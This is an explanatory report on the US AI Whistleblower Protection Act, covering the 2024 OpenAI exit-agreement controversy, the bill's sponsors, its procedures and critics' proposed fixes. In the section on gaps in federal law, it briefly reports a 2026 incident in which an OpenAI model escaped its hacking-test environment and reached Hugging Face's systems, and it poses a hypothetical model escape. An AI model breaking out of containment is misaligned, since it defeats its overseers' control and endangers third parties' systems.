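# The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 and Its Sponsors

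## Why AI company employees asked for legal protection, 2024 to early 2025

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) is a US Senate bill that would bar employers from punishing workers who report dangers from AI, breaches of federal law or security failures to the government, Congress or their own managers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It had not become law by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) rated it the strongest proposal before Congress.

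The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and members who formally add their names to it are cosponsors. A companion bill is a matching bill in the other chamber, and the Act has one in the House of Representatives. Each chamber refers a new bill to the committee responsible for its subject, which can amend it, send it on for a vote or take no action. The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee) has jurisdiction over the Act, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

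A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Retaliation means firing, demotion, threats, blacklisting or other punishment for such a report. The demand for a law against retaliation in the AI industry came from employees of AI companies, mostly at one company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several safety researchers left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the first half of 2024. William Saunders resigned on 15 February and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit by 18 April, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a list of the departures. Jan Leike, who co-led the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, left in May. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's count that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left by August.

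At first, few of them explained why they had left. Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. In May, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper found a reason for the silence in the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which she had seen. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

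The papers combined a nondisclosure agreement with a non-disparagement agreement. The first, which is normal in the industry, forbids sharing confidential information. The second forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism draws on nothing secret. In Whistleblower Network News, Piper gave the example of a former employee who could breach the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper is poor.

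Employees had a financial reason to accept the clause. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time. In a statement of 4 June 2024, reprinted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said he would lose equity that had already vested if he did not sign within 60 days. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common at technology companies, but that a company normally offers a leaver something extra for accepting one. OpenAI was instead threatening to take back what people had already earned. Kokotajlo added that some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading as far as the clause, which came a couple of pages after the warning about equity.

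Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Patel suggested to him that it was worth "at least $2 million", which he did not dispute, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* also gives a figure of about $2 million. These figures are rough because OpenAI's shares had no public market price. He and his wife had considered a tempting argument for signing anyway, that OpenAI would never dare to sue him if he criticised it later. He suspects that many colleagues signed for that reason.

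The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired a little earlier, is even closer to what the Act addresses. By his account, as Zvi summarises it, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI protected its models poorly against espionage, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. HR gave him an official warning for sharing it. When OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The company's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked a document, from which Aschenbrenner says he had removed the confidential material. OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. This is Aschenbrenner's side of the story, and OpenAI had not replied to it when Zvi wrote, more than a week after Aschenbrenner told it in public.

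Within days of Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox the following week had the signatures of Altman and other senior executives on the equity terms. His signature makes his denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read the clause.

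OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in summer 2024 that the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story reprinted in the Press Herald. Zvi had objected in June that OpenAI was promising only not to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. No court or regulator had forced the company to change its position. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and he gives much of the credit to OpenAI's employees, whose support he had not expected.

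### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Five of these were former employees who gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and the other six were anonymous signatories, four of whom still worked there. The remaining two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company who signed by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

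The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, so that staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
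4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request, on public disclosure of confidential information, drew the most criticism. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once their company had one, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that disclosures from leading laboratories could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage an arrangement in which companies let their staff worry about AI in public as long as they leaked nothing. Zvi, who sympathised with the signatories, called the first three requests uncontroversial and conceded that the fourth "is asking a lot". The Act avoids most of this dispute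 because it covers reports to the government, to Congress and inside the company, but does not cover disclosures to the press.

The signatories argued in the preamble that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". None of their four requests, however, was for legislation.

It is less clear how far the complaint applied to the whole industry. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, so the evidence of companies actually silencing employees was still mostly about OpenAI.

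### The securities complaint and Grassley's letter

The next step went through a financial regulator. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US securities markets and forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report violations to it. On 1 July 2024 they followed it with a letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. Their law firm listed the alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

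- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowing.

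The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, make the company inform current and former employees of their rights, and fine it for all the agreements they alleged were improper. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company had already made "important changes" to its departure process and removed the non-disparagement terms. Her response addressed the first allegation but not the alleged requirement of prior consent, which was arguably more serious.

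Whistleblowers had also given the letter to Grassley's office, which passed a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. His staff spoke with OpenAI on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman himself, citing the complaint, the June open letter and a Washington Post report that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. (OpenAI denied cutting corners, while admitting that the launch had been stressful for its teams.)

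Grassley asked OpenAI three questions and set a deadline of 15 August. He first asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions, and requested copies of the new texts. Second, he asked how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed each one. Third, he asked how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. The second question was central to the complaint, because an answer would have shown whether OpenAI had ever used its consent clause to stop a report.

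Bourgeois replied through the press that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protects the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency, and that the company had updated its documents. Altman wrote that he wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. Grassley's spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI had not yet given the senator's staff the agreements they had asked for.

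A few days before Grassley sent Altman his questions, four Democratic senators and an independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had sent their own. In their letter, which is on Schatz's Senate website, they asked for OpenAI's non-retaliation policies and its channels for whistleblowers, among other things.

### The insiders' hearing

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies: Saunders; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the exchanges.

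Saunders gave the senators an example of what an insider might need to report. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He then described the exit agreement and asked that employees have a known contact in government who understands the subject. He also asked that the law protect employees when they suspect a serious risk to society, as well as when they suspect a crime.

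Mitchell's experience showed that the uncertainty extended beyond OpenAI. With no one to ask, she had taught herself when whistleblowing would breach a nondisclosure agreement. She said an employee in that position faces a rich company's lawyers alone and may lose the salary they would need to hire their own lawyer.

Toner said existing law was a poor fit. Congress has regulated so little of the technology that many of the practices that worry insiders are legal. A potential whistleblower therefore has to guess whether a safety problem is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to protect them. In the OpenAI complaint, for example, people worried about AI safety had gone to a securities regulator with an argument about contract terms. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat chairing the hearing, agreed with Toner. He said a company that fails to build safety features may be breaking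 no law, and a strict reading of whistleblower statutes might then leave the person who reports it unprotected.

Three other senators at the hearing, Josh Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, became cosponsors of the Act the following May. Their questions that day were mostly about subjects other than whistleblowing, such as election deepfakes, privacy and OpenAI's safety procedures. Blumenthal, who raised whistleblowing at the hearing, was not among the first cosponsors.

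### The gap in federal law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed laws for one industry or one type of wrongdoing at a time, often after a scandal. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

It is unclear whether federal law protects an AI company engineer who is fired for warning a federal agency about a safety risk, because the engineer may not be able to identify a law that was broken. For example, the engineer might warn that a model about to undergo hacking tests could escape its test environment. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of such a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

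An AI engineer who reports a danger has no whistleblower statute written for the industry and no detailed safety rules to point to, and so is in a much weaker position than an airline mechanic who reports a skipped inspection. Congress wrote a whistleblower statute for aviation, and aviation's safety rules are so detailed that a report of danger is usually also a report of a violation. The same is broadly true for a technician at a nuclear plant.

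Existing laws protect AI company employees only in part. They can use the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 if a company breaks securities law, for instance in what it tells investors about its technology. State laws vary, but most, apart from New York's, protect only reports of illegal conduct. Federal employees have broader protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. That act may therefore protect a government scientist who warns about an AI system, but not the engineer who built it.

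Kokotajlo told Patel in April 2025 that he had been afraid throughout, above all of breaking the law by accident. He wanted it to be legal to tell the government about a dangerous secret project, a more basic step than protection from retaliation. He said this alone would lead some people to speak who otherwise would not. By then the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, had spent months pressing Congress for an AI bill, according to *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* (Schweller, 2025). The bill Grassley introduced a few weeks later would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to people who work on AI in private companies.

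## The senators and representatives behind the bill

Grassley introduced the Act on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors, named in the official text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Elissa Slotkin became the sixth cosponsor that October. No other senator had joined by 12 October 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* by the bill tracker PRIA.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House companion bill, H.R. 3460, on the same day the Senate bill was introduced, with Ted Lieu as its first cosponsor. It had seven cosponsors by March 2026, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. PRIA lists the dates when four of them joined.

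| Member | Chamber | Party and state | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley (sponsor) | Senate | Republican, Iowa | 15 May 2025 |
| Chris Coons | Senate | Democrat, Delaware | 15 May 2025 |
| Marsha Blackburn | Senate | Republican, Tennessee | 15 May 2025 |
| Amy Klobuchar | Senate | Democrat, Minnesota | 15 May 2025 |
| Josh Hawley | Senate | Republican, Missouri | 15 May 2025 |
| Brian Schatz | Senate | Democrat, Hawaii | 15 May 2025 |
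| Elissa Slotkin | Senate | Democrat, Michigan | 8 October 2025 |
| Jay Obernolte (sponsor) | House | Republican, California | 15 May 2025 |
| Ted Lieu | House | Democrat, California | 15 May 2025 |
| John Moolenaar | House | Republican, Michigan | 5 June 2025 |
| Josh Gottheimer | House | Democrat, New Jersey | 8 August 2025 |
| Eugene Vindman | House | Democrat, Virginia | 17 October 2025 |
| Valerie Foushee | House | Democrat, North Carolina | By March 2026 |
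| Josh Harder | House | Democrat, California | By March 2026 |
| Mike Levin | House | Democrat, California | By March 2026 |

The bill's sponsors are seven of the 100 senators and eight of the 435 representatives. Ten of the fifteen are Democrats, although a Republican leads the bill in each chamber.

An earlier bill also offered AI workers some protection. Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk noted that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had included whistleblower provisions in his AI Civil Rights Act in autumn 2024. That bill never got out of committee.

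### Chuck Grassley

Grassley has worked on whistleblower law for four decades, mostly on fraud and other financial wrongdoing. His best-known work is the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act, which he wrote with Representative Howard Berman. Congress passed the original act during the Civil War to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. The amendments give a whistleblower who brings a successful case 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The defendant also has to pay the whistleblower's lawyers, according to a profile by the reference publisher EBSCO.

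The government has recovered more than $75 billion under the law since then, according to Senator Grassley's office in *Crime, Justice & Law Enforcement*. That total covers the whole law, so it does not show how much of the money was recovered because of whistleblowers. Grassley was also behind a 2006 law that modernised the tax authority's whistleblower programme. *Senator Grassley Speaks About Whistleblowing* (Orr, 2021) recounts that in 2021 he backed another law, which kept the whistleblower programme of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator, from running out of money.

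Unlike the False Claims Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not reward workers for reporting, though it would compensate those who suffer retaliation. A warning about a dangerous AI model may save lives without recovering any money that the government could share with the worker. The bill also covers warnings about dangers that break no law, whereas a False Claims Act case requires fraud against the government.

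Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee and co-chairs the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus, which he co-founded. In 2025 he became, for the second time, president pro tempore of the Senate, an office that goes to the longest-serving member of the majority party, according to Senator Grassley's office (2025). The Act is before a different committee, so none of these posts gives him control over it.

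Senator Grassley's public case for the bill is mainly about accountability. When he introduced it, his office quoted him in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as saying that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up". He added that whistleblowers are one of the best ways for Congress to keep pace with the industry. If few laws require AI companies to disclose what they know, Congress depends on insiders to find out.

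Grassley explained himself at more length in June 2025 to A Starting Point, a website where politicians answer questions on video. In excerpts published by his office, he said AI whistleblowers had come to him to tell him "that things aren't right". This is consistent with 2024, when OpenAI whistleblowers gave his office their letter to the SEC and he wrote to the company. He described whistleblowers in general as patriotic Americans who want the government to obey the law and spend taxpayers' money properly.

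He was harsher about nondisclosure agreements that keep people from going to Congress, calling them a violation of free speech and a way of covering up wrongdoing. The free speech argument is legally loose, because the First Amendment restrains the government and these agreements are between private parties. His practical point is stronger, because an employee who believes a contract forbids them to speak to Congress may stay silent even if no court would enforce it.

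Grassley also answered a likely objection from his own party, that the Act would interfere with business. He said he supports free enterprise and sees the government as "legitimately a referee" within it. He also said the bill would not upend nondisclosure agreements or end companies' right to confidentiality. That is largely consistent with the bill's text, which does not ban such agreements, though no contract could waive its protection against retaliation.

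### The other senators

Coons, the first Democrat on the bill, said in his office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that he had long worried that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public. His office presented the Act as a complement to another of his bills, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which is meant to give those groups information that only the companies now have.

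The two bills would reduce that inequality in different ways. A transparency law makes the company share information, while a whistleblower law relies on an employee willing to take a risk. The Act would also do less for researchers and the public, since it does not cover disclosures to them. Coons's earlier work on AI covers American leadership in the industry, intellectual property and possible threats from the technology. Sayidali and colleagues note that in June 2026 he and Grassley proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill.

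In July 2024, Schatz led the senators' letter to OpenAI about its treatment of employees who raise concerns. In his statement on the Act, he said that AI is developing "at breakneck speed" and that "we need to know about the risks that come with it".

The other cosponsors' reasons are harder to establish. Grassley's announcement includes no statement from Blackburn, Klobuchar or Hawley, and their questions at the September 2024 hearing give little indication of why they backed the bill. Slotkin, the only senator to join after the bill's introduction, signed on nearly five months later.

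Grassley, Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley all sit on the Judiciary Committee. But the Act is an employment bill, so the Senate referred it to the HELP Committee, where it has little formal support. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a tracking page last updated in June 2026, lists Hawley as the only cosponsor among HELP's 23 members. None of the committee's ten Democrats had signed on, and neither had its chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Grassley, who chairs Judiciary, could have scheduled a vote there, but Cassidy has that power in HELP.

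### Obernolte, Lieu and the House bill

The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, which handles employment law. Obernolte and Lieu had led the House's bipartisan AI task force together in 2024. Obernolte has since written a much broader AI draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

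Obernolte argues for the bill on different grounds from Grassley. He said that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities "isn't just about workplace fairness—it's a matter of ...". He argues that as AI becomes more powerful and more deeply embedded in infrastructure, people who find potential threats have to be able to speak up.

Obernolte's and Grassley's arguments fit different parts of the bill. Obernolte's concern is close to what the Act calls an AI security vulnerability, a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI disciplined him for a memo about espionage, a similar concern. Grassley's argument fits the other category, the AI violation, which covers breaches of federal law and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The two categories overlap because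 that danger can be to national security.

The choice of argument also affects how the bill looks to companies. Obernolte focuses on the theft of AI models, which companies want to prevent as much as the government does. His argument therefore sets the two against each other less than Grassley's, which is that a company may be hiding something. Employees still need protection despite this shared interest because, if Aschenbrenner's account is right, a company can punish an employee for warning about its own security.

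### Outside supporters

Six organisations endorsed the Act when Grassley introduced it. The National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project support whistleblowers in many industries, and The Anti-Fraud Coalition works against fraud on the government and investors. The Center for AI Policy, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation work on AI policy.

Like the sponsors, the bill's outside supporters gave varied reasons for backing it. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition said whistleblower protections in the AI industry would help insiders protect investors and ensure proper safety protocols. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said engineers and researchers are the first to spot dangerous vulnerabilities, and called the Act a "safety valve" that would bring national security concerns to regulators in time. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the main benefit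 would be giving the federal government accurate information about the dangers of AI.

Later in 2025, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley lists the signatories, most of which fall into four kinds:

- **Whistleblower and anti-fraud groups:** the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network and Psst.org.
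- **AI and technology policy groups:** Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, the Secure AI Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for Humane Technology, Public Knowledge and The Tech Oversight Project.
- **Labour and consumer groups:** the National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA and the National Consumers League.
- **Youth groups:** the Center for Youth and AI, the Design It For Us Coalition and Young People's Alliance.

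CoFund, Demand Progress, the National Decency Coalition and NoSo November also signed. Of the six original endorsers, only the Center for AI Policy is missing from the list.

The groups argued that employees, rather than regulators, have often been the first to warn about new technologies. They cited engineers who exposed the release of powerful AI models without proper safeguards and former staff who disclosed data on digital harms to young people. They wrote that much of what these insiders revealed was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Helen Toner and Richard Blumenthal had described the same gap at the 2024 hearing.

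No AI developer signed the letter, but the software industry has lobbied on the Act. Legisletter counts eight lobbying filings on it, all by BSA The Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies. The count does not show whether BSA supported the bill, opposed it or wanted changes.

### Departures from the Senate

Two of the seven senators are about to leave. Klobuchar and Blackburn both won elections for governor in November 2026, in Minnesota and Tennessee.

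Klobuchar becomes governor of Minnesota on 4 January 2027, a day after the current Congress ends, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). She can keep her Senate seat until just before then. Depending on when she resigns, either she or the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, will appoint a temporary successor, and voters will fill the seat in a special election in November 2027.

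Blackburn also has to resign from the Senate before she can become governor (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026). Motycka expects her to resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January (*The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn’s Senate Replacement*). Her appointed successor would serve until the November 2028 election (Skinner, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*, 2026).

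Both can therefore remain senators until the Act lapses on 3 January. But if Grassley reintroduces the bill in the next Congress, he would lose Klobuchar almost at once and Blackburn within two weeks, leaving Hawley as the only other Republican from the original group. Coons will still be there, having won another six-year term in November (Byrne, 2026, *Sen. Coons wins easy reelection, securing another 6 years in U.S. Senate*). Grassley, Hawley, Schatz and Slotkin were not up for election in 2026.

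## What the bill would protect, and where critics find gaps

The bill's central rule is that an employer may not retaliate against a worker because of a lawful report about AI. Definitions take up about half of the ten-page official text and determine how broadly the rule applies.

### Who could report, about what, and to whom

The Act covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, so it extends well beyond AI developers. For example, a hospital technician who reports a dangerous diagnostic system could use it.

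The whistleblower's report must concern an AI violation or an AI security vulnerability. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means".

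The bill would protect a worker who reasonably believes that the conduct fits one of these definitions, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. For example, an engineer who warns, on good evidence, that a model can help people build weapons would keep her protection if later tests showed that it cannot.

The Act protects reports to:

- regulators, law enforcement agencies and the Attorney General;
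- any member or committee of Congress;
- the worker's own supervisor;
- anyone else working for the employer who, as the worker reasonably believes, has authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations. It does not cover disclosures to the press, the public or watchdog groups. Disclosures to company directors, such as the security memo Leopold Aschenbrenner shared, may not be protected either, because a company could argue that an outside director does not work for it.

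### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor. The Labor Department would investigate the retaliation, not the AI danger the worker reported. The bill would not create an office to receive warnings about AI or require anyone to investigate them. The National Whistleblower Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025) blurs this point by describing the bill as a guide to disclosing AI problems to the department.

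The Act borrows its procedure from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), part of the aviation whistleblower law of 2000. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles whistleblower complaints, reproduces the text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. It works as follows:

1. The worker files a complaint within 90 days of the retaliation.
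2. The department hears the employer's side and has 60 days to investigate. It must dismiss the complaint unless the worker makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the punishment.
3. If the department finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order, which includes giving the worker the job back.
4. Either side has 30 days to object and request a hearing. An objection does not suspend the reinstatement. If neither side requests a hearing, the order becomes final and no court can review it.
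5. An administrative law judge holds the hearing, and the department's Administrative Review Board decides appeals, as OSHA (2015) explains in a rule on similar complaints. The final order is due within 120 days of the end of the hearing.
6. The losing side has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the final order.

If the department has issued no final decision after 180 days, the worker could sue in a federal district court and have a jury decide the case, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. Many workers would probably get this option, because the periods for investigation, objections and the final order add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing.

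The burdens of proof favour the worker. She has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, but not that it was the only cause. The employer then wins only if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. That is harder to meet than the usual civil standard, which requires a party to show that its version is more likely than not. In their clause-by-clause critique, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) rate this arrangement as best practice.

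The Act applies these burdens of proof to complaints before the department but does not specify which apply in lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, expressly applies the same burdens to both. Without a similar provision, an employer could ask a judge to apply a standard that is harder on the worker.

The deadlines for lawsuits are even easier to misread. The Act sets limits of six years from the retaliation and three years from when the worker knew, or should have known, the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean that the later of the first two limits applies. The text does not say so, but the ten-year limit would have no effect if the earlier one applied.

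However, a worker can sue only after complaining to the department, and the Act sets no deadline for that complaint. The Act is most naturally read as applying the aviation law's 90-day deadline. An engineer fired on 1 March would then have until 30 May to complain. If she found a lawyer in June, she might already have lost a claim that the Act appears to keep open for years. The railway whistleblower law, reproduced by OpenJurist, uses the same aviation procedure but sets its own 180-day deadline, and the Act could do the same with one added sentence.

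### What a successful claim would be worth

A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, which include legal costs and fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. The department or court can add "any other appropriate remedy".

Suppose a company fires an engineer earning $300,000 a year because she reported a danger, and she is out of work for 18 months. Her back pay would be $450,000, and the company would owe her double that, $900,000, before interest and damages. Any money she earned elsewhere in the meantime would normally reduce the sum.

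Many AI engineers who lose their jobs lose equity as well as salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If the engineer in the example would also have received $300,000 a year in shares, counting them as back pay would raise her award from $900,000 to $1.8 million.

It is unclear whether a court would find that the Act protects equity. The Act does not mention it, and Sayidali and colleagues list this among its three main gaps. The text offers some help to a worker whose company takes back shares she already owns, because it forbids discrimination in the conditions of "post-employment" as well as employment. Protection for unvested shares is less certain. Gitau and colleagues think the Act probably covers them, but note that courts have called such losses speculative. In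 *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California court held that stock options are not "wages". A ruling on state wage law would not settle the meaning of a federal act, but employers could cite it.

A judge might well resolve the question in the worker's favour, but the worker has to decide whether to speak long before that. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the bill that would expressly make equity clawbacks a form of retaliation. This would address the threat in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements.

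Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, because an award of this size means little to a company that spends billions on staff shares. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, about 55 times the engineer's $900,000. Such a fine would deter retaliation better than the present remedies, but it would also give companies a much stronger reason to oppose the bill.

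### How courts have read "substantial and specific danger"

Courts have already interpreted this phrase in cases that federal employees brought under the Whistleblower Protection Act. A leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too little money and too few officers. Her agency dismissed her the next year.

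In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit appeals court listed three factors for judging a danger: how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The court also cited two examples from a 1978 Senate report. General criticism that the Environmental Protection Agency is doing too little would not be protected, but a nuclear engineer's warning that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be.

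In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied the test and held that the law protected Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had named a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. The law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more, because on its own it described no danger.

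If courts read the Act in the same way, an engineer who reports that a particular model has escaped its test environment would have a good case, but one who warns that AI may become uncontrollable in ten years probably would not. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, also expect the Act to leave out highly speculative future harms. Some signatories of the 2024 open letter were worried about such harms, so the Act would address only part of their complaint. Sayidali and colleagues are right that the standard does not require a catastrophe, but the danger still has to be concrete and fairly close.

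Chambers's case is also relevant to disclosures to the press, which the Act does not mention. Gitau and colleagues would protect whistleblowers who go public if official channels have failed, if using them would be futile, or if a serious danger is imminent, but never for disclosing classified information. The court protected Chambers for something she told a newspaper, so Gitau and colleagues go too far in calling direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in US law. Such protection would, however, be new for most private companies, where trade secrets are at stake.

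### The employer's response to the danger

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a danger. The AI bill also requires a failure to respond appropriately to that danger. Gitau and colleagues say this requirement has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and want to remove it. They argue that workers would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

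The reasonable-belief test weakens this criticism, because the worker would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. But the test does little for a worker who is fired before the company has time to respond. If an engineer discovers a danger on Monday, tells her manager at once, and is fired on Tuesday, she can hardly claim she believed the company had failed to respond. The Act could then protect a second warning better than a first one, although a company benefits most from hearing about a danger early.

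### The limits of the other definitions

The phrase "any violation of Federal law" is broad in that it covers violations that endanger no one, as long as they relate to AI work or occur during it. An accountant who reports fraud in a model-development budget could qualify for protection.

The bill's protection for reporting legal violations covers only federal law, which excludes much of the AI legislation written so far. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have passed or considered AI laws, and Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who report violations of such laws. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) says that whistleblower protection achieves less without meaningful AI laws whose violations employees can report. Where there is no such law, workers have to rely on the bill's danger standard.

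Luskin wants the definition to include a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols, such as the rushed testing that OpenAI employees described in 2024. This would give workers a specific standard to cite while federal rules are sparse. It could also discourage companies from writing strict protocols, since vague ones are harder to violate.

The Act's definition of an "artificial system" excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors and map navigation. The exclusion presumably keeps complaints about everyday software out of the Labor Department. But companies now build capable AI assistants into office software, and an employer could argue that those fall outside the Act. A worker could answer that the separate definition of "artificial intelligence" has no such exclusion and also includes techniques such as machine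 learning, but the text does not resolve the conflict.

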